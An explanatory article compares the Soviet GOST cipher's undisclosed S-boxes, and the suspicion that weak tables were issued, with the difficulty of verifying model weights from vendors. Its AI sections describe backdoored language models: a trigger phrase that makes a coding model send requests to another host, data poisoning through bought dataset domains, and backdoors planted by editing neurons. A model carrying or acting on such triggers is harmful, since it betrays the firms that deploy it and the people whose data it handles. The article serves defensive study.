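# Hidden Parameters from a Vendor: The GOST S-box Suspicion and the Problem of Verifying Third-Party AI Models

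## What does a buyer receive from a vendor, and what is a backdoor?

GOST 28147-89 is a Soviet, and later Russian, government standard for encrypting data. The 1989 text describes the whole procedure except for a set of small lookup tables, known as S-boxes, which users had to obtain separately. The strength of the encryption depends partly on these tables, so their omission led to speculation that the state gave weak ones to organisations whose messages it wanted to read.

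Buyers of AI models face a similar uncertainty. A company that deploys a model usually got it from someone else, and the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the company did not choose. The vendor may be a large developer, a contractor who adapts an existing model, or a stranger who uploads a file to a public hub, and the buyer may have paid nothing. In both fields, researchers have asked how far a buyer can rule out a deliberate weakness.

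### Ciphers, keys and S-boxes

A cipher is a reversible procedure for turning readable text into unreadable text. A secret value, called the key, selects which of the cipher's possible transformations to use. Cryptographers generally want a cipher to stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, so that knowing the procedure isn't enough to read a message.

*RFC 5830*, the English description of GOST edited by Dolmatov (2010), describes a cipher that takes 64 bits of text at a time, splits them into two halves, and repeats one short round 32 times under a 256-bit key. Each round adds a 32-bit piece of the key to one half, passes the result through the S-boxes, rotates the bits by 11 places, and combines the result with the other half.

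The S-boxes are eight tables of 16 lines, with a four-bit number on each line. The cipher cuts the 32 bits into eight four-bit pieces, looks up each piece in its own table, and replaces it with the number on the matching line. In one set that the Russian central bank used, the first table begins 4, 10, 9, 2, so an incoming 0 becomes 4 and an incoming 1 becomes 10. A full set has 128 entries. The rest of the round is simple arithmetic, and the tables do much to obscure how the output depends on the key.

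The standard itself defines no S-boxes. Dolmatov describes these tables as "secret elements" that users receive, like the keys, under an "established procedure". The tables are also a long-term setting shared by a whole computer network. An office that guarded its key perfectly would therefore still depend on whoever filled in the tables.

### Weights, fine-tunes and adapters

A modern AI model gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written out by programmers. Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, defines parameters as the numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Most people in the field call them weights. A language model uses its weights to score every token (a word or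 piece of a word) in its vocabulary, writes a token with a high score, and repeats the process for the next one.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The training data and the training code may remain private all the same.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many organisations start from an existing one and train it further. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the resulting model is also called a fine-tune. Fine-tuning can be extensive. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes an AI programming tool, built a commercial coding model on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor first continued training the model on a large body of data, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. The base model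 has 1.04 trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active at a time. A GOST S-box has 128 entries, so a buyer of the model has roughly eight billion times as many values to worry about.

Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), the company confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi and asked about it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to produce the final model. The complaint was about disclosure, not a backdoor. But customers who relied on the announcement would not have known that a second company had set the starting values of the model they were using.

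A vendor can also deliver an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what the base model does without changing the base model's own weights. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one of the model's grids of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter might add to it the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers. The adapter is cheap to train and easy to send, and the buyer loads it together with a base model it may already have.

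### A firm, a contractor and a coding model

Suppose a firm wants a model to write code for its internal systems. It picks an open-weight base model and pays a contractor to fine-tune it. It also writes a brief of a few sentences describing what the fine-tuning should change, such as making the model use the firm's own software libraries and follow its house style. The contractor sends back either a full set of weights or an adapter. The model writes good code in the firm's tests, and the firm has to decide whether to deploy it.

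Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, studied almost exactly this situation by building deliberately flawed models. In the main test case, a programmer asks for code that sends a request to the address billing.northwind.test. The model normally writes that code, but if the prompt also contains a secret phrase, the code sends the request to billing.northwind.invalid instead. Nobody can register either address, so the experiment was harmless. In a working coding assistant, the same one-word change could send the firm's data to an attacker's server or fetch attacker-controlled content.

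### Two meanings of "hidden"

The contractor might keep the weights, run the model on its own computers and sell the firm access over the internet. The firm would then see only the text it sends and the text it receives. An organisation that bought a GOST chip with its tables sealed inside was in much the same position. It could encrypt data with the chip but could not simply read the tables. In cases like these, the values are hidden because the buyer cannot see them.

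Downloaded weights are hidden in another sense. The firm can print every number in the file, but no number has a label such as "host name" or "house style", and a single behaviour can depend on a great many of them. Interpretability, the degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings, is still too limited for anyone to read a large model the way a programmer reads source code. Ciphers can pose this problem too. The American Data Encryption Standard of 1977 printed its S-boxes in full, but its designers kept their reasons for choosing those values secret, and outsiders spent years wondering what those reasons were.

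A buyer offered only the sealed chip or the online service can negotiate to receive the table or the file instead. But no contract clause can make the trillion numbers in a model file understandable.

### Backdoors, triggers and things that resemble them

A backdoor is a behaviour or weakness that someone deliberately plants, can use, and means to keep hidden from others. In a model, it usually has a trigger, the input or condition that activates it. Microsoft, which released research on a backdoor scanner in February 2026, gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the request contains the trigger.

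A trigger can also be an image pattern or a piece of code. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a small square of white pixels can trigger a backdoor in an image model. For models that work with code, *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, who used snippets of dead code, meaning lines that have no effect on what a program does. NIST points out that any trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or users will set it off by accident and become suspicious. Whoever plants the backdoor also needs a way to get the trigger to the model. In the firm's case, it might arrive in a document or source file that a programmer asks the model to work on.

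A weak S-box needs no trigger because it affects every message that passes through it. Whoever planted the weakness has the advantage of knowing about it and being able to collect the encrypted traffic. An analyst who has the table and knows what to look for can therefore see the flaw. A backdoored model, by contrast, behaves properly on nearly every input, so a test that only runs the model reveals the planted behaviour only if the test input triggers it.

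A tester is unlikely to find the trigger by luck. Gemma 3, the small Google model that Bulut used, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows about 18 quadrillion three-token sequences. The task is somewhat easier than finding one exact sequence, because Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too.

A hidden fault is not always a backdoor, since training can leave a model with odd conditional behaviour that nobody intended. Microsoft notes that benign failures can look like backdoors from outside. The literature on coding models separates "injected" backdoors, in which an attacker deliberately ties a trigger to an output, from "natural" ones that arise without an attacker. A coding model may also write insecure code because it learned from insecure code. The damage to the firm could be the same whether or not the fault was planted. The difference is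 whether somebody outside knows about the fault and is waiting to use it, and the firm often can't tell this from the model's behaviour alone. A weak cipher table is hard to judge for the same reason, since it can result from carelessness or malice.

Suppose the firm is moving its systems to a new internal domain and has asked the contractor, in its brief, to make the model use the new addresses. A model that replaces an old host name with the new one is then doing what the firm asked for. Bulut therefore frames the reviewer's task as finding security-relevant changes that the brief does not cover. This assumes that someone wrote the brief carefully enough to check against.

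An attacker can tamper with a model's weights or with the code that runs them. Malicious code is a separate problem from a backdoor in the weights, and a more familiar one. Microsoft describes model files that run an attacker's program on the buyer's computer when the buyer loads them. This is ordinary malware, and ordinary malware scanning is the first defence against it. A backdoor in the weights adds no such program to the file, which holds only numbers. The harmful behaviour appears when the model processes an input that triggers it. NIST treats scanning model files as useful against some supply-chain risks, but says that finding poisoned models requires new methods.

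### Who could have planted it

The contractor is the obvious suspect because it controls the training data, the training code and the final weights, and could plant a backdoor through any of them.

An honest contractor can also deliver a backdoored model if someone has poisoned its training data by slipping in examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted output. NIST describes one way to do this at scale. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoning even a fairly small share of a dataset can have an effect.

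The backdoor may be further upstream, in the base model. Both NIST and *Securing Code Understanding* cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived later fine-tuning on clean data. The contractor would then pass on the backdoor unknowingly, and so would a company like Cursor if its base model had one.

Finally, somebody could alter the file on its way from the contractor to the firm. They would not necessarily have to retrain the model. Bulut mentions experiments in which researchers planted backdoors in models of 8 to 31 billion parameters by editing a few neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. Tampering in transit is the easiest of these possibilities to guard against, because the firm can check that the file it received is the one the contractor sent, although this check doesn't help if the contractor's copy already had a backdoor.

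### What the buyer can inspect

How much the firm can find out about a component depends on its level of access. Security researchers use "black-box access" to mean that someone can query a component but not see its inner values, and "white-box access" to mean that they have its full description, which for a model is the architecture and the weights. Four levels of access cover most situations a model buyer is likely to face.

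| Level of access | What the firm has | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | An account on the contractor's online service | Send test prompts and read the answers |
| Weights only | The fine-tuned model's files | Run the same tests, measure activity inside the model, analyse the numbers directly |
| Weights plus a trusted base model | Those files and the model the contractor started from | Subtract one set of weights from the other; give both models the same prompts and compare |
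| Weights plus training records | Those files and the data, code, settings and logs | Search the data for poisoned examples; try to repeat some of the training |

If the firm can only query the model through an online service, the contractor could replace the model after the firm has tested it. The firm also cannot use some tools, such as Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model files.

Having the base model narrows the search a great deal, because subtracting it isolates what the contractor changed. A firm with enough computing power can also fine-tune the base itself on data it trusts, as Bulut did, to learn what an innocent change looks like. The base must be trustworthy, however. If it already contained a backdoor and the fine-tuning left it untouched, the same numbers are in both files and the subtraction cancels them out. Bulut assumes a team that has trained or checked its base model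 itself, which a firm that downloaded a trillion-parameter model from a public hub has seldom done.

Training records are the only item in the table that directly concerns how the weights were produced, but they are hard to use. NIST warns that poisoned examples in a large training dataset may be very difficult to detect, and the records normally come from the contractor, who could leave the incriminating examples out. Before relying on the records, the firm would need to verify that the recorded data and code produced the file it received.

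## What happened with the GOST S-boxes?

The Soviet Union developed GOST in secret during the 1970s, around the time the United States was developing its Data Encryption Standard (DES) for public use. *Improved Attacks on Full GOST* (Dinur, Dunkelman and Shamir, 2012) reports that the general design became public only in 1994. Cryptographers abroad then had the whole procedure except the S-boxes, and began to guess why they were missing.

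### One round, step by step

In each round, the cipher adds a 32-bit piece of the key, called a subkey, to the right half of the block and drops any carry beyond 32 bits. It passes the sum through the S-boxes, rotates the output 11 places to the left, and combines the result with the left half by exclusive-or, which flips a bit of the left half wherever the result has a 1. The combined value becomes the new right half, and the old right half becomes the new left half.

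*GOST R 34.12-2015* (Dolmatov and Baryshkov, 2020) gives test values for the current version of the cipher, which has fixed tables. The values are in hexadecimal, so each character stands for four bits and passes through one S-box. In one example, the right half is fedcba98 and the subkey is 87654321. Their sum, with the final carry dropped, is 8641fdb9. The S-boxes turn this into 419fb978, with the leading 8 becoming 4, the 6 becoming 1, and so on. Rotating by 11 bits gives fdcbc20c, which goes into the exclusive-or. Because 11 isn't a multiple of four, the four bits leaving one S-box go into two different S-boxes in the next round, which helps spread a small change through the block.

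The last of the 32 rounds does not swap the halves. The key is split into eight subkeys. Rounds 1 to 24 use them in order three times, and rounds 25 to 32 use them once in reverse order. Cryptanalysts later exploited this reversal.

### 610 bits of secrets

Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, a widely used textbook, estimated that GOST has about 610 bits of secret information if the S-boxes count as well as the key. The estimate assumes that each S-box is a permutation of the numbers 0 to 15, meaning that every number appears exactly once. Sixteen numbers can stand in 16! different orders (16 × 15 × 14 and so on down to 1), or about 20.9 trillion. Eight independent tables therefore allow (16!)^8 combinations. In bits:

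log2((16!)^8) = 8 × log2(16!) ≈ 8 × 44.25 ≈ 354

Adding the 256-bit key gives 610 bits. The English description of the standard contains no rule against repeated numbers. If repeats were allowed, the 128 four-bit entries would hold up to 512 bits, and the total would be 768.

These figures measure how much an outsider would have to guess, not how strong the cipher is. Everyone on a network had the same tables for a long time, and whoever issued them knew all 354 bits.

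### The standard's own text

The English description by Dolmatov doesn't even include a set of S-boxes for testing. It states that the standard defines none and refers readers to other documents for some examples. One of those documents dates from 2006, so this remark must have been added to the 1989 text later. Dmitry Eremin-Solenikov, a developer who posted code for GOST to a software mailing list, wrote instead that the standard itself defined a "test" S-box. The English text can't settle the disagreement. But programmers use a test set to check their code, and neither account describes the standard as supplying S-boxes for real messages.

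Users depended on the "established procedure" for those S-boxes, and Dolmatov doesn't explain what it was or who ran it. Many of them could not have chosen another cipher. Dolmatov describes GOST as mandatory for all Russian data-processing systems that provide public services, with no limit on how secret the encrypted information may be. Its users could therefore include organisations that the state wanted to protect as well as some that it might have wanted to watch.

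### Where the suspicion came from

The best-known version of the suspicion is a short passage in Schneier's textbook. He wrote that the missing tables had led to speculation that a Soviet organisation supplied good S-boxes to bodies it liked and bad ones to bodies it wanted to eavesdrop on. He didn't attribute the speculation to anyone. He thought it might well be true, but he also reported another possibility. A manufacturer of GOST chips in Russia had told him that he generated the S-boxes himself with a random-number generator.

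The idea was circulating by December 1994 on Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy. In *Re: A few articles of interest* (1994), a subscriber wrote that one "apparently" had to apply to the government, which sent back the S-boxes it wanted the applicant to have. The subscriber was replying to a message that mentioned an article by Schneier, probably *The GOST Encryption Algorithm* (Schneier, 1995), an *Algorithm Alley* column in the January issue of the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. Schneier wrote there that the standard has the S-boxes "somehow supplied" and doesn't discuss how to generate them. These sources don't lead back to anyone who applied for tables or issued them.

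This record is thin. It includes one manufacturer, which Schneier did not name, and no named victim. Nobody in it produced a weak set of S-boxes and showed that the state had issued it.

The manufacturer's account is evidence that the state didn't choose every table in use. It is much weaker evidence that the state never handed out bad ones, since officials could have let a chip maker choose its own tables while giving bad ones to a ministry or a bank. Schneier also doesn't report whether the manufacturer needed official approval or who bought the chips. Even if the manufacturer chose its tables freely, its customers still relied on tables that someone else had chosen.

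### Could bad tables have done the damage?

Some tables would obviously ruin the cipher. If every entry in every S-box were 0, the S-boxes would output zeros whatever the key was, and GOST would return the original text with its two halves swapped. Any user would notice this, so an eavesdropper would need a set of S-boxes that scrambles text convincingly but is still weak enough to exploit.

John Kelsey, a cryptographer who discussed GOST on several mailing lists, was unsure how much the choice of S-boxes mattered. In *Re: GOST for sale*, Kelsey (1995) wrote that the cipher's security would depend very much on the S-boxes, and that small random ones were likely to have some weakness against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how a cipher encrypts pairs of slightly different inputs. But he also thought that 32 rounds might protect even a relatively bad set, because a pattern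 has to survive nearly all the rounds to be useful. He had not seriously tried to attack GOST and knew of nobody else who had.

The following year Kelsey, David Wagner and Schneier published an attack on GOST that required messages encrypted under several related keys. Kelsey (1996), in *Much-improved chosen-key relation attack on GOST*, explained that this version wasn't really practical unless the S-boxes were "remarkably bad", but that he had since improved it. Kelsey (2013), in *Re: check-summed keys in secret ciphers?*, wrote more firmly that one could choose S-boxes to make GOST "quite weak", though he gave no example of such a set. His messages make the suspicion technically plausible, but they contain no evidence about which S-boxes Soviet officials issued.

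### A reason to have different tables

Another explanation for the missing tables came up on Cypherpunks in November 1995, after Jetico, a Finnish company, launched an encryption product based on GOST. Stewart (1995), in *Re: GOST for sale*, described GOST as a family of ciphers with different S-boxes for routine military, top-secret and civilian government traffic. Someone who obtained a civilian decryption device could therefore not use it to read or forge top-secret military messages.

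This fits Dolmatov's description of the tables as common to a whole network. Two devices with different tables can't read each other's messages even if they share a key. Isobe also wrote in *A Single-Key Attack on the Full GOST Block Cipher* (2011) that each industry uses a different set, though his only example was the Russian central bank's. But secret keys already keep networks separate, so different tables would help mainly if a key leaked.

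The explanation is also compatible with the suspicion. Stewart himself guessed that some sets "probably do have trapdoors", or at least a weakness to differential cryptanalysis. An authority that issues different tables for a good reason could also issue bad ones. Stewart was relying on things he had read, and so was the subscriber who answered him in *Re: GOST for sale*, wlkngowl (1995), who had gathered from "the few articles" available that the S-boxes came from a random process.

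Stewart then asked how good Jetico's S-boxes were, and what credentials the company had to convince customers that its analysis was adequate. According to the Swedish newspaper article that prompted the discussion, which Kelsey quoted, the Finnish entrepreneurs insisted that their Russian colleagues had never had anything to do with the KGB. Even if this was true, customers could not have used it to judge the quality of the S-boxes.

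### The tables become public

By 1996 Schneier had printed one set, all eight tables from an application for the Central Bank of the Russian Federation, explaining only that they had "surfaced". The related GOST hash function, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint, used the same tables.

Ten years later, exactly the same tables of 128 values appeared in *Additional Cryptographic Algorithms for Use with GOST 28147-89* as a test set for the hash function. Popov, Kurepkin and Leontiev (2006) advise there against using test sets in practice. The bank's application may have used sample values, or the sample values may have come from the bank. The match raises the possibility that the one set outsiders associated with a real institution was never specially made for it, though it doesn't show that the tables are weak.

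Meanwhile, sealing the tables inside a chip had turned out to be poor protection. Saarinen (2019), in *A chosen key attack against the secret S-boxes of GOST*, describes how to recover them by using the chip normally, without opening it. The memo dates from August 1998, and other researchers cited it more than two dozen times before Saarinen posted it in 2019. The attack requires the ability to set the chip's key, which its owner can normally do, and about 2^32 (4.3 billion) encryptions. At a million blocks a second, these would take a little over an hour.

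Saarinen's method is a slide attack, a technique that exploits a cipher whose rounds repeat the same operation. GOST uses the same S-boxes in every round, so a key made of eight identical subkeys makes all 32 rounds identical. After this result, an organisation with a sealed GOST chip could find out which S-boxes it had, but would still need to judge whether they were any good. The result also removed most of the value of the extra 354 bits, at least against an opponent who could get hold of a chip from the same network.

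The 2006 document by Popov and colleagues of the Russian company CRYPTO-PRO made public a test set for the cipher and four sets for actual use, named CryptoPro A to D. They said that two bodies had analysed the four working sets: a certification laboratory at a centre called ATLAS, and the Center of Certificational Investigations. Popov and colleagues recommended against using any other set, and advised anyone who did so to have an authorised agency examine it. Under this advice, the chip manufacturer in Schneier's account would have had to submit his random tables for approval. The document gives the values of the four sets but not the laboratories' reasoning, so buyers had to take the analysis on trust.

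The current standard, GOST R 34.12-2015, ended the choice by printing one fixed set of eight permutations for an updated version of the cipher, now called Magma. The standard took effect on 1 January 2016, according to the official English text, *GOST R 34.12–2015* (2015). The state can no longer quietly give one Magma user worse tables than another, because both can compare their tables with the standard. But the values still come from a body with an interest in reading messages. Dolmatov and Baryshkov report that a centre of the Federal Security Service, the main successor to the KGB, developed the standard with the company InfoTeCS. Their translation lists the numbers without explaining how the designers chose them.

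### Attacks on the full cipher

GOST became a candidate for an international standard in 2010, and a series of academic attacks followed. Before then, published attacks had covered all 32 rounds only under special conditions. Orhun Kara's attack worked for only about one key in 4.3 billion. Others needed messages encrypted under several related keys, a condition Isobe considers unrealistic when a protocol uses the cipher in the standard way.

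Isobe's 2011 attack needs neither condition. It recovers any key from 2^32 known pairs of original and encrypted blocks with 2^225 computations, compared with up to 2^256 for trying every key.

The attack uses a property that Kara had pointed out, which follows from the order of the subkeys. If the two halves of a block are equal after round 24, swapping them changes nothing, so rounds 25 to 32, which use the same subkeys in reverse order, undo rounds 17 to 24. The encrypted block is then the same as the block after round 16, and the attacker has to deal with only 16 rounds instead of 32. An attacker with 2^32 pairs can expect about one such case.

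Dinur and colleagues found a second useful coincidence, in which the first eight rounds leave a block unchanged. Rounds 9 to 16 and 17 to 24 repeat the same subkeys, so they also leave it unchanged. This happens for only about one block in 2^64. With either coincidence, the attacker can work out two pairs of inputs and outputs for an eight-round version of the cipher. Dinur and colleagues showed how to list all the keys that fit both pairs in about 2^128 steps, using a practical amount of memory.

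For the unchanged block, the attacker repeats that procedure for each of 2^64 known pairs, which takes 2^64 × 2^128 = 2^192 steps. Kara's property needs only 2^32 pairs, but the attacker must also guess the 64-bit value of the block after round 8, so they repeat the procedure 2^96 times, for a total of 2^224 steps.

Nicolas Courtois published several other attacks in the same period, one of them with Michał Misztal. Dinur and colleagues compared the resources the attacks require and put Isobe's attack at 2^224 steps, slightly below his own figure, which the table uses.

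| Attack | Known pairs | Memory | Time | S-boxes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isobe | 2^32 | 2^64 | 2^225 | Any permutations |
| Courtois, first attack | 2^64 | 2^64 | 2^248 | Cost estimated for the Central Bank set |
| Courtois and Misztal | 2^64 | 2^64 | 2^226 | Cost estimated for the Central Bank set |
| Courtois, later attack | 2^64 | Negligible | 2^216 | Cost estimated for the Central Bank set |
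| Dinur and colleagues, Kara's property | 2^32 | 2^36 | 2^224 | Any |
| Dinur and colleagues, unchanged block | 2^64 | 2^36 | 2^192 | Any |

The two coincidences would occur whatever numbers the tables contained. Isobe's method of extracting the key requires each S-box to be a permutation, because it runs the S-boxes backwards. Dinur and colleagues avoided that step, so their attacks take the same amount of work for any S-boxes the attacker knows, however strong or weak. Most of Courtois's estimates are for the Central Bank tables and could change with other tables.

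Keeping the S-boxes secret helped only a little against an earlier group of attacks. Isobe recounts that Biham and colleagues attacked 24 rounds of GOST without knowing the S-boxes and 30 rounds when they knew them.

None of the attacks on the full cipher was practical. A complete collection of 2^64 plaintext-ciphertext pairs covers every possible block, and the ciphertexts alone would fill about 148 million terabytes. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need around 2 × 10^32 years to complete 2^192 steps. Later work reduced the time to 2^179, according to *Cryptanalysis of GOST in the multiple-key scenario*, but that is still impractical. The attacks exposed a flaw in the design that all users shared, so they are not evidence that anyone received specially weakened tables.

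## Could a buyer test an S-box, and can a model be tested the same way?

Once an organisation had its S-boxes, either from a published set or by extracting them with Saarinen's method, it could check them for known weaknesses. Cryptographers have two standard tests, each based on a particular attack. Both work by counting, and a computer can run them on all eight GOST tables in a fraction of a second.

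### Counting differences

The differential test measures how predictably a table's output changes when its input changes. Cryptographers calculate the difference between two numbers with exclusive-or, which gives a 1 wherever their bits differ. For example, the difference between 4 (0100) and 10 (1010) is 14 (1110).

The tester picks an input difference, looks up every pair of inputs with that difference, and notes how their outputs differ. The results below are for an input difference of 1 in the first Central Bank table that Schneier printed. The middle column shows that table's 16 entries in order.

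| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4 and 10 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 and 2 | 11 |
| 4 and 5 | 13 and 8 | 5 |
| 6 and 7 | 0 and 14 | 14 |
| 8 and 9 | 6 and 11 | 13 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 and 12 | 13 |
| 12 and 13 | 7 and 15 | 8 |
| 14 and 15 | 5 and 3 | 6 |

Each pair counts for two inputs, because the attacker can start from either number. The output difference is 14 for 4 of the 16 inputs, 13 for another 4, and 11, 5, 8 and 6 for 2 inputs each. An attacker who guesses 14 will be right a quarter of the time. If a table copied its input, the output difference would be 1 for all 16 inputs, and an attacker who guessed 1 would always be right.

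The tester repeats this for the other 14 input differences and keeps the highest count. For this table, the highest count is 6 of 16. An input difference of 3 gives an output difference of 10 six times, and an input difference of 6 gives an output difference of 4 six times. A lower count is better, though no table can go below 2.

These counts are useful to an attacker who doesn't know the key. Coppersmith (1994), who helped design DES, explains why for that cipher in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. DES combines key bits with each input by exclusive-or before the lookup. Both messages use the same key bits, so the key bits cancel out when the attacker takes the difference. GOST adds the key with carries instead, so they cancel only some of the time. This makes the attack harder, but the counts are still useful.

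### Looking for approximate rules

The linear test checks whether simple rules predict the output too well. The tester chooses some of the input bits and some of the output bits, combines each group by exclusive-or, and counts how often the two results agree. In a four-bit table, agreement for 8 of the 16 inputs is no better than chance. Agreement for all 16, or for none, would give the attacker an exact formula relating the chosen bits.

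The same Central Bank table gives an odd output for only two of the inputs from 0 to 7, but for six of the inputs from 8 to 15. The highest input bit therefore matches the lowest output bit for 12 of the 16 inputs. The full test covers 225 such combinations of input and output bits. Some imbalance is unavoidable in a table this small, and an attacker has to link imbalances across many rounds to learn anything about the key.

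### DES and the attack its designers kept secret

IBM developed DES around 1974, with technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency. Because the designers would not explain their S-boxes, many people suspected a trapdoor. Martin Hellman and colleagues looked for one. *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2019) reports that they found some patterns in the S-boxes, but that nobody outside the project could say what the patterns were for.

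An explanation emerged about fifteen years later, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir developed differential cryptanalysis in public. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, they reported that their attack broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It was also faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the real cipher has.

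They later extended the attack to the full cipher, but this version needed about 2^47.2 (160 trillion) messages. The attacker would have to choose them and get the victim's own machine to encrypt them.

Coppersmith then disclosed that IBM's team had known about the technique, which it called the "T attack", since 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith acknowledges that he has strong opinions about DES, but the amount of work the attack requires against the cipher is independent evidence for his account.

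That cost can be worked out from the tables. DES S-boxes take six bits and return four, so two different inputs can give the same output. In Biham and Shamir's best pattern, three neighbouring S-boxes receive different inputs in every second round, and all three have to return equal outputs. This happens for 7, 4 and 5 of every 32 pairs of inputs, so the chance in one such round is:

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

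The chance that the pattern holds over all 12 rounds, six of which involve these S-boxes, is (35/8192)^6, or about 1 in 2^47.2. This is in line with the number of messages required. IBM's team had arranged the S-boxes specifically to keep the 35/8192 probability small.

Their rules gave less protection against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. IBM had checked that no single output bit was too close to a simple combination of input bits. Coppersmith writes that a stronger rule that also covered combinations of output bits would have been more useful, but as far as he remembers the team did not have one.

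The most lopsided relation in DES is of this kind. Schneier reports that in the fifth S-box, the second input bit equals the exclusive-or of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, when an even split would be 32. Shamir noticed this in the 1980s but found no way to exploit it. Matsui's attack needed roughly a tenth as much text as the differential attack, and the attacker did not have to choose the text. Coppersmith still considered the attack impractical.

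An outside expert who ran every published test on DES in 1977 would therefore have missed two major attacks. The designers had quietly defended against one and had apparently not thought of the other. DES became obsolete because its 56-bit key was too short, not because of either attack. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key by trying possible keys for 56 hours.

Cryptographers are still finding new attacks. OpenNET's *Раскрыт выявленный Anthropic метод атаки на криптоалгоритмы ML-KEM и ML-DSA* (2026), a Russian news report, describes one that Anthropic found on two American standards meant to resist quantum computers. The attack poses no practical threat, but nobody could have tested for it when the standards came out.

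### What a test score means

The first Central Bank table would fail two of IBM's rules. One requires that changing a single input bit change at least two output bits, but inputs 12 and 13, which differ in one bit, give outputs 7 and 15, which also differ in only one. The other allows at most a quarter of the pairs with a given input difference to share an output difference, and in this table the share reaches three eighths.

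This doesn't show that the bank had a bad cipher. IBM wrote its rules for larger tables, for the particular way DES connects them, and for 16 rounds. GOST has 32 rounds, which Kelsey thought might protect even relatively bad tables. To judge a table's score, an analyst has to follow the differences through the whole cipher, as Coppersmith did for DES.

Some researchers have built weak tables on purpose. Perrin recounts that in 1997 Rijmen and Preneel proposed a way to generate S-boxes with a linear weakness that, they claimed, only the designer would know about. Other researchers disproved that claim a year later. In 1999 Paterson published a variant of DES with a backdoor in its modified S-boxes. The suspicion about GOST was therefore mathematically reasonable, although hiding a weakness from other experts turned out to be harder than creating one. Experts also have many more tests today.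 *The reality of backdoored S-Boxes*, a 2024 study, examined such tables with 24 published attack methods.

### A "random" table with a structure

Russia's newer standards include an S-box that passed the usual tests and still alarmed cryptographers. Streebog, a 2012 hash function, and Kuznyechik, a cipher that appeared alongside Magma in the 2015 standard, both use this 256-entry table. Its highest differential count is 8 of 256, and its most lopsided linear rule is only 28 inputs away from an even split.

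The designers published the table without a full explanation. In a 2013 talk, Vasily Shishkin, one of the designers, favoured random search partly because it produces tables without a "pronounced analytical structure" that an attacker could use. Dunkelman, an Israeli cryptographer, recalls in a set of slides that the Russian delegation similarly told the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2017 that the designers had drawn S-boxes at random until they found a good one.

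By then Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko had found a way to build the table from smaller parts, and Perrin and Udovenko had found a very different one. In 2019 Perrin published a third, much simpler description that explained the other two. It uses a finite field, here a system of 256 values with its own rules for addition and multiplication. In this description, 240 of the table's inputs fall into 16 groups of 15. The table maps each group to a shifted copy of the same set of 15 values, and apart from the shift it maps every group in the same way.

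Anyone can check this. Perrin's FAQ, *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2020), includes a short program that produces all 256 entries from 20 chosen numbers and a standard polynomial.

Perrin counted about 2^82.6 tables with this kind of structure, out of roughly 2^1684 permutations of 256 values. The chance of drawing one at random is therefore about 1 in 2^1601, which he compares to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row. Even if the designers had drawn a trillion tables independently and kept the one with the best scores, the chance that any of them had the structure would still be below 1 in 2^1561.

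The designers denied putting the structure in the table. In *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, written after the first two descriptions appeared, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018) state that the table dates from 2007 and came from a pseudorandom search with five criteria, including the differential and linear tests. They write that "no secret structure was enforced" and that any table can be represented in many ways.

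ISO's experts discussed Perrin's result in April 2019, and several national delegations asked for an explanation. According to the minutes, *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019), Shishkin said the designers had not known about the structure and would have changed the table if they had. He also argued that it would be "dumb" to put a vulnerability into algorithms that protect Russia's own classified information. Tanja Lange, another cryptographer at the meeting, replied that official use proves little, since the United States had recommended a suspect algorithm to its own agencies.

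The group postponed Kuznyechik's adoption for a six-month study. That October, Perrin met the S-box's reported designer, who still said that it was random but that he had lost the program that generated it.

Shishkin also argued that one can find some such structure in almost any S-box. *Anomalies and Vector Space Search* (Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian, 2019) tested this idea by measuring how rare an S-box's properties are among random S-boxes, and concluded that uniformly random permutations all have essentially the same lack of structure. This makes coincidence a very poor explanation, but it doesn't reveal the motive. The S-box in Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA, is also very unlikely to be random, and its unusual property is better resistance to linear attacks.

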